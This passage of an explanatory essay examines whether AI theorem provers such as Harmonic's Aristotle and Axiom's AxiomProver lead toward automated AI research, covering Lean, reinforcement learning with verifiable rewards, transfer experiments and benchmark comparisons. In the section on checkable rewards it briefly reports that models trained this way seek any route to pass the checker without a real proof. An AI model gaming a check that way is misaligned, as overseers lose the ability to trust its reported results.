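# Mathematical AI as a stepping stone to automated AI research

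## What the claim says and what AI research consists of

AI theorem proving means using AI to prove mathematical statements. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work that improves AI systems, from choosing ideas to running experiments and judging the results. Some companies expect progress in theorem proving to lead to advances well beyond mathematics. Harmonic, a startup, is working towards what it calls "Mathematical Superintelligence", an AI that surpasses the best human mathematicians. Carina Hong, who founded the rival startup Axiom, believes AI will reach general intelligence through mathematics, according to *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, a profile by the venture firm Madrona. Critics reply that machine learning advances mainly by experiment, so AI researchers would seldom need even a superb theorem prover.

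### Proofs that a program can check

Here is a proof, in ordinary mathematical language, that the square of an odd number is odd. An odd number has the form 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. This has the same form, so it is also odd. The reader fills in the algebra and decides whether each step holds, which is easy here but very hard in a hundred-page argument.

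A formal proof leaves the reader nothing to fill in. Its author writes it in a language so strict that a program can check every step. The most used language and checker is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Here is a complete theorem in it:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The statement comes after the colon. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves any equation with the same thing on both sides. If the second 2 is changed to a 3, Lean reports an error, as *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), a post on the programming blog Overreacted, demonstrates. The theorem about odd squares takes four short lines, as de Moura shows in *Lean* (2026), and the key line supplies the number 2k² + 2k, as the version in words does. De Moura also gives a faulty proof that 3 is odd, which uses k = 2. The statement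 is true, but 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, so Lean rejects the proof.

Lean makes the final check with what its reference manual describes as a minimal kernel, a small program that only checks proofs. The tools that help people and models write proofs may contain bugs, but their output still has to pass the kernel. Finding a proof is a separate and usually far harder problem. The textbook *Mathematics in Lean* proves 2 + 2 = 4 with one word. It also states Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines but leaves the proof blank. The human proof runs to more than 100 pages.

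Lean's approval of a proof depends on the axioms, the statements the proof takes for granted. With the axiom 2 = 3 added, as in Overreacted's example, Lean will accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 6. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, reminds users that a valid proof may establish something other than what its author had in mind. For example, if an engineer wants to verify a program that sorts lists but states only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the theorem.

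### Why a checkable answer makes a good reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding answers that a program verifies as correct. When that program is Lean, the model writes many attempted proofs of a statement, and Lean accepts or rejects each one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with other statements. No person has to grade the proofs, so the cycle can run as often as computing power allows, and an invalid proof gets no reward however confidently it is written. If every attempt fails, though, the model has no success to learn from, so the statements must be near the limit of what it can already prove.

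Harmonic trains its prover, Aristotle, partly by reinforcement learning. According to the abstract of a Harmonic talk, *From Gold Medals to Guaranteed Reasoning*, on the security-research site SoS-VO, formal mathematics provides an unambiguous standard of correctness and "a rich feedback signal for learning". The signal is rich partly because Lean displays what remains to be proved after each line, so even a failed attempt shows where the prover got stuck.

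A model under this kind of training will also find any way to pass the check without proving the theorem. The Lean Language Reference therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code. For high-stakes cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a separate trusted file. A tool then builds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves that statement.

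Programs other than Lean can also check a model's work, by comparing a numerical answer with the known one or running code against tests. These checks are easier to run but less strict, since a wrong argument can produce the right number. They also work outside formal mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, contrasts two early approaches. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a formal checker to generate large amounts of training data, while OpenAI's o1 used reinforcement learning to improve the model's written chains of reasoning, which taught it to catch its own mistakes and break problems into simpler ones.

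### What AI researchers do all day

Whether any of this helps with AI research depends on what AI research is. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) broke the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, on the model of the US government's O\*NET database of occupations, and grouped them into six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adopts the same six for sorting the work of its coding agents. One modest project, an attempt to improve a model with a new training recipe, would pass through all of them:

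- Decide: the team chooses whether a recipe that helped a small model deserves an expensive trial on a large one.
- Design: a researcher plans which versions to compare, so that a difference in the results will point to the recipe and to nothing else.
- Build: someone writes the training code and removes duplicates from the dataset.
- Run: someone watches the logs overnight and restarts the job when a machine fails.
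- Analyse: the researcher reads through the model's answers to see whether the higher score reflects a better model or a quirk of the test.
- Communicate: the researcher writes a memo so that another team does not repeat the experiment.

Researchers follow the order of the list only loosely. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who described moving back and forth between steps. A surprising result halfway through a project leads to a smaller project to explain it, with its own hypotheses and experiments. One interviewee estimated that a fairly complex training method takes about five rounds of debugging. Six of the eight stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, but these take little dedicated time, and engineering and debugging take up most of the working day. Coding agents have changed that balance since 2024,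 but the tasks that take the most time are still not the ones that matter most.

A proof could help AI researchers by giving them a reason, at the design stage, to expect a training rule to behave well. It could also supply a faster algorithm to implement, or guarantee that a piece of code does what it should. It is harder to see how a theorem would help someone monitoring logs overnight or a team deciding what to drop.

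### General intelligence and automated research

Hong's thesis concerns general intelligence, meaning ability across nearly all the intellectual work people do. Harmonic's founders, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, similarly expect mathematical skill to carry over to science, engineering and beyond in Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*. The claim that mathematics leads to automated AI research is a different one, and in practice either claim could be true without the other. An automated AI researcher needs to be good at the six phases but might be useless at running a factory. A system with broad ability could in principle do AI research but still make slow progress because it lacked computing power.

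Experts disagree about how closely the two abilities are related. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Some participants found it self-evident that an AI highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought each new field would require its own costly data and adaptation.

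The phrase "recursive self-improvement" makes the two conclusions easier to confuse. Strictly, it means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Sequoia Capital applies it to Harmonic's training, in which Lean checks proofs, allowing rapid cycles of reinforcement. This training makes the prover better at proving but does not require it to design a better prover.

### Four links from mathematics to AI research

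Progress on theorems might carry over to AI research in at least four ways, which call for different evidence. It helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence, because Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast automation and people who expect slow automation can each explain away unwelcome results. One observer may see a bottleneck where another sees a source of future growth.

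The most direct version of the claim is that skill transfers, so that ability trained on mathematics carries over to other work. Tenev and Achim support it by analogy with people who excel at mathematics, who often do well in other quantitative fields. But shared talent or schooling might explain that pattern, so it does not show that practice at proofs makes anyone better at anything else. A proper test would give one copy of a model extra training on mathematics and another copy an equal amount on something else, then compare them on research tasks such as diagnosing a failed training run. A clear advantage for the first copy would confirm transfer. The claim would be weakened if models that are good at proofs did no better than guesswork at choosing between research ideas. The fact that new models beat old ones at both mathematics and research is weak evidence of transfer, because the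 new models usually also had more data and computing power.

Transfer of training method means that developers work out how to train a model on mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then train models for other work in the same way. Evidence for it would be a documented case of a method that first succeeded on mathematics and then produced gains on software or experiments. The link weakens if the method fails wherever no program can check the answer. It also weakens if developers could have worked out the method equally well on computer code, which has its own automatic tests, because then they didn't need mathematics.

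One way mathematical AI can contribute to AI research is by finding a theorem or algorithm that directly improves how people build AI. This link is the easiest to verify, because someone can put the result into a real training system and measure the time or money saved with everything else unchanged. Even a deep result contributes little in this way if it holds only under assumptions that real networks violate, or if its advantage appears only at sizes nobody uses.

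A weaker claim is that developers can use mathematics scores as a yardstick for a model's general capability, which helps them choose which training experiments to continue. This requires gains in mathematics to predict gains on research tasks, including for models that weren't used to establish the pattern. Scores that have reached their ceiling can't predict those gains. Epoch AI also warns that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Fine-tuning a small language model is easy to score, but a researcher's job is closer to coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

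### The reply

The case against mathematical AI as a stepping stone starts from how people improve neural networks. They change the data, the network or the training rule, train a model, and look at the result. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described deep learning as experimental. Toner and colleagues use the term "serial experimentation" for fields in which even top experts cannot think their way to an answer, because each trial has to inform the next. They raise it as an obstacle to AI's success outside AI research. The case against the stepping stone applies the same point to AI research itself, because deduction cannot supply information that exists only once a training run has finished.

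Critics add that few advances in deep learning were derived from theorems. Descriptions of researchers' daily work aren't enough to support this claim. Owen's interviews show how researchers spend their time, but not where their best ideas came from, and an idea that began as a theorem can still need months of engineering.

Then there is the arithmetic of bottlenecks. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

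speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If mathematical derivation takes 5% of the time in AI research, a machine that does it instantly makes the whole process about 5% faster. Even if AI instantly did the work that now takes half the time, the pace would only double. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. It also names computing power as a constraint that may matter more as others ease. People at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue. That takes research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth studying before the results are in, and Lean cannot check it.

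The formula assumes that the slow parts stay slow, but in the most explosive scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, faster progress soon overcomes these bottlenecks. It may also be possible to automate judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

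The reply is also stronger against some links than others. It is strongest against mathematical results as inputs, and it casts doubt on transfer of skill, since skill at deduction may be the wrong skill. It does little to weaken the case for transfer of training method. A reward scheme that researchers perfected on proofs could produce a much better coding agent, and that agent could run thousands of experiments, even if no theorem ever improved a training run.

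## Harmonic and Axiom: theorem provers as a road to general intelligence

Harmonic and Axiom argue mainly that training an AI to prove theorems will make it better at many other things. Investors like the idea. Less than a year after starting work, Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). But the founders have made several claims, and only some are about general intelligence.

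### What the founders claim

In its launch statement, Harmonic promised that mathematical superintelligence would speed up science and engineering. It added that developing such models would "push the boundaries of AI research" and lead to more powerful AI in other domains. This is about as close as Harmonic comes to a claim about automated AI research. It isn't very close, because people would learn something useful from building the prover, but the prover itself would only prove theorems.

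On Sequoia Capital's podcast in about autumn 2024, Tudor Achim called the transfer of mathematical skill to science and engineering a "bet", and said it did not cover history essays. Harmonic's technical report *Aristotle* (October 2025) makes the stronger claim that mathematical reasoning has "the potential to unlock a much broader set of reasoning abilities". By early 2026, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Mathematical Superintelligence*, Achim was presenting "mathematics is reasoning" as a core thesis of the company, though he still drew the limit at "anything that's quantitative and logical in nature". Vlad Tenev went further, saying he could imagine the system one day pulling in the news, writing down axioms and checking facts about current events.

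Carina Hong makes the larger claim that "Math is AGI [artificial general intelligence] because that is the starting point of reasoning," as she told Madrona, an investor in Axiom, in mid-2026. She plans to go from mathematics and code to physical engineering, and then to everything else. In December 2025 she had called mathematics the "bedrock" for fields as far apart as physics and tax law, and argued that mathematical skill transfers to those fields but not the other way around (Harvey, 2025, *Meet the 24-Year-Old Who Raised $64M to Build an AI Mathematician*).

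Hong also told Madrona, "We're not far, I think, from building an AI that can do AI research." She was talking about progress in coding, and she allowed that the bar could be as low as getting papers into a leading machine learning conference. In a more mathematical version of the idea, she told Thought Economics she hoped that an AI mathematician, coupled with a strong coding system, might finally make progress on parts of deep learning theory and so support an AI researcher, which would make mathematical results an input to AI research.

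Axiom claims a route to general intelligence and Harmonic claims a route to superhuman quantitative reasoning, but neither says that its prover will take over AI research. Both companies also promise verified software and hardware, neither of which requires general intelligence.

### How Aristotle finds a proof

Harmonic's system, Aristotle, combines a search over Lean proofs, a component that guesses intermediate results, and a separate engine for geometry. The search starts from a statement in Lean with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. A large language model reads what remains to be proved and suggests a next step, usually one or a few lines of Lean. Lean runs the step and either rejects it or returns what is left to prove.

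Suppose the statement is that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One possible step splits the problem into two cases, n even and n odd, and succeeds only if Aristotle can prove both. If it can't prove one of them, a different step may work, such as rewriting the expression as n(n + 1). The search therefore alternates between choosing among steps, where one success is enough, and proving the cases a step creates, where all must succeed. Aristotle picks the most promising step and then works on the hardest case it leaves, because proving the easy case is useless if the other can't be proved. It also tries to prove the negation of a goal, which lets it abandon false ones.

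Choosing the most promising step means balancing steps that look good against steps the search has hardly tried. Aristotle uses a variant of a rule called PUCT, familiar from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. In its standard form, the rule picks the step *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the current estimate of how well *a* will turn out, and P(a) is the weight the model gives *a* in advance. N is the number of visits to this point in the search, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried *a*, and c is a constant. Every new attempt at *a* shrinks the second term, so the search eventually tries steps it has neglected. Aristotle estimates P(a) by sampling suggestions from the model and counting how often *a* comes up.

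A long proof would be too much for this search alone, so the second component divides the work. It writes a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas (small results that build up to the theorem) and translates the statement of each lemma into Lean. The model uses Lean's error messages to correct its translations. The search then tries to prove the lemmas. If the theorem is still unproved, the model receives information on which lemmas now have proofs and writes new ones to fill the gaps.

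Many of the guesses are bad, but this matters less than it might seem because Lean rejects invalid proofs. On one problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, Aristotle's draft confused a sequence that always decreases with one that decreases at some point. The formal proof kept the draft's idea and corrected this error.

Yuclid, a fast program that runs outside Lean, handles plane geometry problems by applying a list of geometric rules to a diagram and solving the resulting equations.

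Training uses the same search. Aristotle tries to prove a large collection of statements, and the model then trains on the non-trivial proofs it finds, which improves the next search. At the Olympiad, Harmonic ran a version of this loop on the contest problems themselves. When a round failed, the team retrained the model on records of its own search and tried again.

### Axiom's loop of conjecture and proof

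Axiom wants AI to come up with the questions too. In the plan Hong described in November 2025 on TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong*, a conjecturer proposes new statements and a prover tries to prove them.

Suppose the conjecturer proposes that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. This is true from n = 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41 × 41. Hong's design includes a search for counterexamples, which should catch a case like this before the prover attempts a proof. If a conjecture survives, the prover tries to prove it in Lean. The system can add a proved result to a knowledge base for later proofs to use, and it also learns from failed attempts. A translator from ordinary mathematics into Lean lets the system draw on what mathematicians have already written.

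Lean gives the prover a natural reward by checking its proofs, but the conjecturer has no equivalent. A machine could endlessly produce theorems like 1,000,001 + 1 = 1,000,002, all verified by Lean, without getting anywhere. Hong told Thought Economics that conjecturing is still an open research problem because nobody can simply run a conjecture to see whether it was a good one. Deciding which statements deserve a proof takes research taste. Of the parts of Axiom's loop, conjecturing most resembles AI research and gets the least help from Lean.

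### The Olympiad and the Putnam

Aristotle solved the first five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, a score that earned human contestants a gold medal. Harmonic's staff translated the problem statements into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an unknown value, a language model with basic programming tools proposed candidate answers for Aristotle to prove. Aristotle used a model with more than 200 billion parameters and ran many copies of its lemma component in parallel. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same five problems with proofs in ordinary language, which human judges marked.

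Axiom chose the Putnam, the most prestigious undergraduate mathematics competition in North America. On 6 December 2025, an official proctor gave Axiom the exam's twelve problems in two halves, each as that half of the exam began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver proved all twelve in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. It finished the other four over the following days, according to *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom's repository of the proofs.

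Madrona calls this a perfect 120 out of 120. Among 4,335 students, the top score was 110 and the median was 2, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). But the students had only six hours. In that time AxiomProver completed eight proofs, which would be worth 80 points, an excellent score but 30 points below the top student's. Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* points out that nobody knows what the students or other AI systems would have scored with more time.

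AxiomProver works differently from human mathematicians on individual problems. One problem took it 518 minutes and 2,054 lines of Lean, although Axiom's mathematicians had the same idea and could sketch the argument in a couple of paragraphs. Almost no one in the office could solve another problem, which AxiomProver solved in five hours.

### Is mathematics the same thing as reasoning?

Neither company has formalised its own argument, which is a little ironic. It goes roughly like this:

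1. Mathematics is reasoning in its purest form.
2. A proof checker supplies unlimited, reliable reward, so AI can become superhuman at mathematics.
3. Skill at mathematics carries over to other kinds of reasoning.
4. Therefore AI trained on mathematics will reach general intelligence.

Achim equates mathematics with reasoning because a good explanation in any field, whether physics, taxes or the beginning of the universe, has to be consistent, follow from other facts and be open to checking by others. This is a fair account of how to present a conclusion, but it leaves out where the facts come from and how to choose between explanations that are all consistent.

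If a training run's error shoots up overnight, the cause could be a corrupt batch of data, a faulty chip, or a training rule that changes the parameters too much at each step. An engineer can deduce what effects each cause would have. But all three explanations are logically consistent, so the engineer has to read the logs or run the job again to choose between them.

Achim accepts more of this than the slogan suggests. Achim expects AI to have theoretical explanations for everything by 2030, including perhaps five rival theories that unite gravity with quantum mechanics. Physicists would then have to wait for new colliders to find out which was right. AI research is arguably already in that position, with more plausible ideas than it has the computing power to test.

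Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, pressed Achim on whether an AI trained inside a formal system could ever come up with new ideas as Einstein did. Achim answered that Einstein's theory fits rigorously into existing geometry, so a language like Lean could express it. That's true, but Einstein had to think of the theory before anyone could formalize it. Axiom concedes a similar point about mathematics, where competitors are given a statement to prove, whereas researchers have to introduce definitions and find the abstraction that makes a problem easy to solve.

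### How much reward a checker can supply

The premise about reward is more convincing. Achim contrasts mathematics with games such as Go, where a program that improves by playing itself must stop improving once it plays perfectly. Mathematics has no last theorem and so, in Achim's words, "no upper bound". The method has worked in competitions, where AxiomProver solved all six Olympiad problems in 2026.

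However, the reward is only as reliable as the formal statement, because Lean checks the proof but not whether the statement was translated correctly. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran an AI prover on a public collection of conjectures in Lean. The prover disproved the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago, because the Lean version had left out a hypothesis. Large training sets are exposed to the same problem, because nobody can translate so many statements by hand. Harmonic uses an automatic translator, and when a statement comes with a proof in ordinary language, a model also judges whether the formal proof is faithful to it. Both the translator and the judging model can make mistakes.

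Lean also gives limited feedback. It shows what remains to be proved but, as Achim told Sequoia Capital, not whether the system is getting closer to a proof. Rewarding every correct proof may also reinforce bad methods. Brute force solves easy problems early in training, but a model that relies on it has no other method when problems get hard. Harmonic therefore aims to reduce the computation needed for future proofs, which rewards efficient proofs without encouraging brute force. According to Achim, its researchers strike this balance by intuition, so training still depends on human judgement even when proofs can be checked reliably.

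### Does the skill carry over?

The founders' evidence for transfer is mostly about people. Tenev found code and contracts easy after abstract algebra, and Hong notes that many top law students have a background in science or engineering. Achim gives more relevant evidence, saying it is an "open secret" in the industry that training on code improves scores on reasoning tests, but this supports training on code rather than mathematics. Axiom's best evidence is a score of 98.93% on a software verification benchmark, where Hong says two older provers scored 11% or 12%. The benchmark is in Lean, though, so the task is still close to proving mathematical theorems.

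Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a more direct test. They trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Average mathematics scores rose from 28% to 50% with imitation and 54% with reinforcement learning. On science, coding, planning and medical questions, the average rose from 30% to 45% with imitation and 51% with reinforcement learning (the mean of the four published scores; the paper prints 60). On conversation, following instructions and similar tasks, imitation cut the average from 46% to 21%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53%. Mathematics training can evidently improve other skills, depending on the method. But no copy got an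 equal amount of training on another subject, so the experiment can't show that mathematics works better than other subjects would. Base models can also gain marks just by learning to format their answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), one base model already formatted its answers correctly on a test of school mathematics, and reinforcement learning on counterexamples raised its score only from 83% to 88%.

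Later experiments comparing subjects weaken the startups' case. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its mathematics. Science improved somewhat when the model trained on other subjects, but logic and puzzles hardly improved unless it trained on them directly. Mathematics thus gained more from the other subjects than they gained from it, which is close to the reverse of Hong's "bedrock". In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model further training on puzzles alone, and its ceiling on hard competition mathematics rose from 16% to 36%. All these models are small, and none of them learned from Lean proofs, so larger provers may behave differently. The evidence so far supports some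 transfer from mathematics but gives no reason to think that mathematics is the best place to start.

Even much stronger transfer wouldn't show that theorem provers lead to general intelligence. Hong says of a model trained on mathematics that "you can't make a good writer or poet out of it", and Achim limits the claim to quantitative and logical reasoning. Turing Post describes Axiom as betting on "specific superintelligence over general models", which seems at odds with the claim that "math is AGI". The founders are describing a superb technical reasoner, which might be enough for AI research. But an AI researcher also has to weigh uncertain evidence and choose which experiments to pay for, and the transfer experiments tested neither ability.

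### General models against specialised provers

The startups' more immediate problem is that general-purpose models have become very good at Lean. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise, which he called the bitter lesson. Achim says Harmonic believes in it and has consolidated much of the Olympiad version of Aristotle since 2025.

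Moalla and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, tested how far the lesson applies to theorem proving. Their program, h1, wraps a general model in a simple loop. The model edits a Lean file, and Lean checks every edit and returns the errors. The model can also search Lean's mathematical library and test fragments of a proof. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the proof fails, a model summarises what worked and what didn't, and the next round starts from that summary. The loop stops when a proof passes or the money runs out. h1 doesn't direct the model to guess lemmas or search a tree, though the model can do either.

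| Test | h1 with a general model | Specialised prover or workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2025, 12 problems | 12 with GPT-5.2, for $565 in total | 12 with Numina's agent, under a $1,800 cap |
| Olympiad 2026, 6 problems | 6 with GPT-5.6 Sol, at about $8 each | 6 with AxiomProver, cost not reported |
| Past Putnam problems, 672 | 672 with GPT-5.5, at about $18 each | 672 with Aleph Prover, at about $74 each |
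| Advanced algebra, 100 problems | 43 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 with Leanstral 1.5 |
| Doctoral exam theorems, 23 | 9 with Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 with MerLean, using the same model |

The comparison with Leanstral matters because Leanstral was trained specifically for Lean, while DeepSeek V4 Flash is a cheap general model. DeepSeek V4 Flash also matched the 50 solutions that AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised prover, found on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. Its estimated cost was under 30 cents a problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also settled eight of 236 problems listed as open. In the same year, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

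Specialised systems still beat h1 in two comparisons. MerLean, a workflow with set stages and roles, kept its one-problem lead when both systems used Opus 4.7, although h1 solved 13 problems with the next version of Opus. A more elaborate DeepMind system solved a problem of Paul Erdős that h1 failed to solve in sixteen attempts. Math Inc's OpenGauss, a general coding agent instructed to plan, prove, review and plan again, solved eight of the 23 doctoral exam theorems, the same number as the best of four h1 runs with the same model.

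This is strong evidence against elaborate workflows, since most of the comparisons are with systems built around general models. It is weaker evidence against specially trained provers, because the main comparisons leave out Aristotle and include AxiomProver only in a tie. General models may have seen some of the older problems in training, so where possible the researchers used models that predate the problems. Good engineering still matters a lot. With the same model and a $20 limit per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 past Putnam problems, while another simple loop with a clumsier connection to Lean solved 18.

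The companies behind these general-purpose models have also trained them heavily on mathematics and code, which may well be part of why they are so good. Axiom and Harmonic could be right about the value of mathematical training and still lose to companies that combine it with training on everything else.

### What checking is still worth

The startups reply that better general models make verification more valuable. Achim traces Harmonic to a 2023 thought experiment about asking a future model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory. The model might return 100,000 pages, which would probably contain a mistake and which no human could digest. Tenev raises the same concern about software, citing a web browser of about 1.5 million lines written by AI agents, and questions who would read all that code to find the security holes.

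Moalla and colleagues agree that formal checking has to keep up with what AI produces, and journals have begun to publish formally checked results. Axios reports that Axiom has placed papers that pair an ordinary proof with a Lean certificate. But this is a stronger argument for Lean, which anyone can use for free, than for specialised provers. If a general model can write the Lean proof itself, its users get the same certainty without buying a second AI.

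The startups are left with a narrower business. Axiom offers a set of Lean tools that customers can combine with any model, including competitors' models. Hong also makes a commercial argument for transfer. Axiom can train on mathematics, where data is "kind of free", and sell to chip designers, whose data is valuable. She told Madrona that AxiomProver had verified part of a circuit that was too large for the industry's standard checkers, though still much smaller than a whole chip. The proof was a few hundred lines of Lean, while most of Axiom's Putnam proofs are thousands of lines long. Hong thought Axiom could possibly have served that customer without winning the Putnam.

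## OpenAI: how mathematics guided its models and then lost priority

OpenAI once had a specialised theorem prover, a neural network that its researchers trained to write proofs in Lean. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) reports that by February 2022 the prover had solved a range of school competition problems, including two adaptations of Olympiad problems. Unlike Harmonic and Axiom, the company then built general-purpose models and used mathematics mostly to test whether they were improving. In September 2026, when those models were solving some of the most famous open problems, its chief scientist wrote that making them even better at mathematics research was not a priority.

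### Why OpenAI chose mathematics

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to write out a chain of thought before they answer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, traces the company's confidence in this method to RLSlow, a project in mid-2023. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls a night at the office after the first results, when he thought less about the benchmark scores than about how to alert people to what was coming.

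To develop such a model, researchers have to know whether each change made it better, which is hard to tell for most kinds of work. A program can pass its tests and still be badly organised, or fail on a case nobody thought of. In a spring 2026 interview, which The Transcript Desk published in edited form as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said that mathematics had been the "North Star" for OpenAI's reasoning models because it largely avoids this problem. It is much easier to tell whether a model has solved a mathematics problem, and problems of any difficulty can have a definite answer. At first the models failed simple problems. Later they solved those but failed at Olympiad level, so the researchers always knew what to work on next.

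This argument is about measurement, so it would hold even if mathematics made the models better at nothing else. But Pachocki also claimed "a definite transfer from mathematical reasoning to AI research", and noted that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or in other theoretical fields. This analogy between people and models is no stronger here than when Harmonic's founders make it.

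Pachocki was already speaking of mathematics as partly a past priority. He said the models had become good enough to change the economy, so OpenAI now cared more about how useful the next ones would be in the real world. By then the company had a new guiding goal, a fully automated AI researcher, as Heaven (2026) reported in March in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

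### Long proofs and "AGI time"

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, thinks mathematics is easy to mark and also tests the right ability, because a proof requires long, consistent reasoning and a single mistake ruins it. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* summarises his view from a company podcast.

Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time and never rechecks its work. The chance that a proof of k steps is entirely right is 0.99^k, which is 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% raises the chance for 500 steps to 61%. A model that regularly finishes very long proofs must therefore be extraordinarily accurate or, more plausibly, good at finding and fixing its own mistakes. Bubeck wants to carry that ability over to fields such as biology and materials science. He compares this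 to students learning mathematics because it forces them to think logically, though few will go on to write proofs.

He also proposes measuring this kind of progress in "AGI time", the time a person would need to do the thinking that a model can reproduce. Two years earlier, the models could reproduce minutes of a student's thinking. By the time of the podcast, they could reproduce days or even a week of it, and OpenAI's next target was weeks and months.

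Catching one's own mistakes is useful in AI research, where a single bug in the training code can invalidate a week of experiments. But a wrong step doesn't always ruin research the way it ruins a proof. A researcher who tests a hypothesis and finds that it is wrong has still done useful work. A model could reason deductively for a month without error and still be poor at deciding how far to trust a noisy result.

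Pachocki has an argument that partly closes this gap. A mathematics problem that needs a year of work may have a completely precise goal, but what to do on the first day is wide open, and the solver has to judge for months whether partial work is leading anywhere. Pachocki thinks this is largely the same difficulty that makes it hard to train models for fields such as medicine and law, and he reported encouraging signs from reinforcement learning on more general tasks. If he is right, working on very long mathematics problems is practice in research taste. But after a year a mathematician either has a proof or doesn't, whereas a team with a new training method has a set of scores and can keep arguing about whether the method will work on a larger model.

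### From the Olympiad to ten open problems

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal, without internet access or coding tools. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted in Analytics Insight, credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more computing power while the model answers. He said the method was not specific to the task.

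The medal was less informative than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. OpenAI's and Google's models solved five problems rated from 5 to 25 and failed one rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Google had already announced in May that another of its models had solved a problem rated 30, so the Olympiad placed AI's ability between medium and brutal difficulty, which was roughly known already. Epoch AI did find a real advance in the proofs themselves. Each model had a single submission and produced five proofs in ordinary language without a logical gap, although no program could check such proofs for it. This may matter more than the medal for AI research, because Lean can't check most of that research either.

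Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave another reason for caution at the time, in a comment that Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, but good research takes months or years. Litt thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Anthropic proved the hypothesis with AI sixteen months later, in November 2026.

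OpenAI's models reached research mathematics well before that. In February 2026 the company ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge in which leading mathematicians set problems from their own fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that marking the attempts requires expert help. The model was still in training, and a researcher prompted it by hand to meet a one-week deadline. One problem came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and he told his interviewer that he had seen the model produce ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to have in a week or two.

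In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős from 1946. Place n points on a flat surface, and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A cleverly rescaled grid does a little better, with about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

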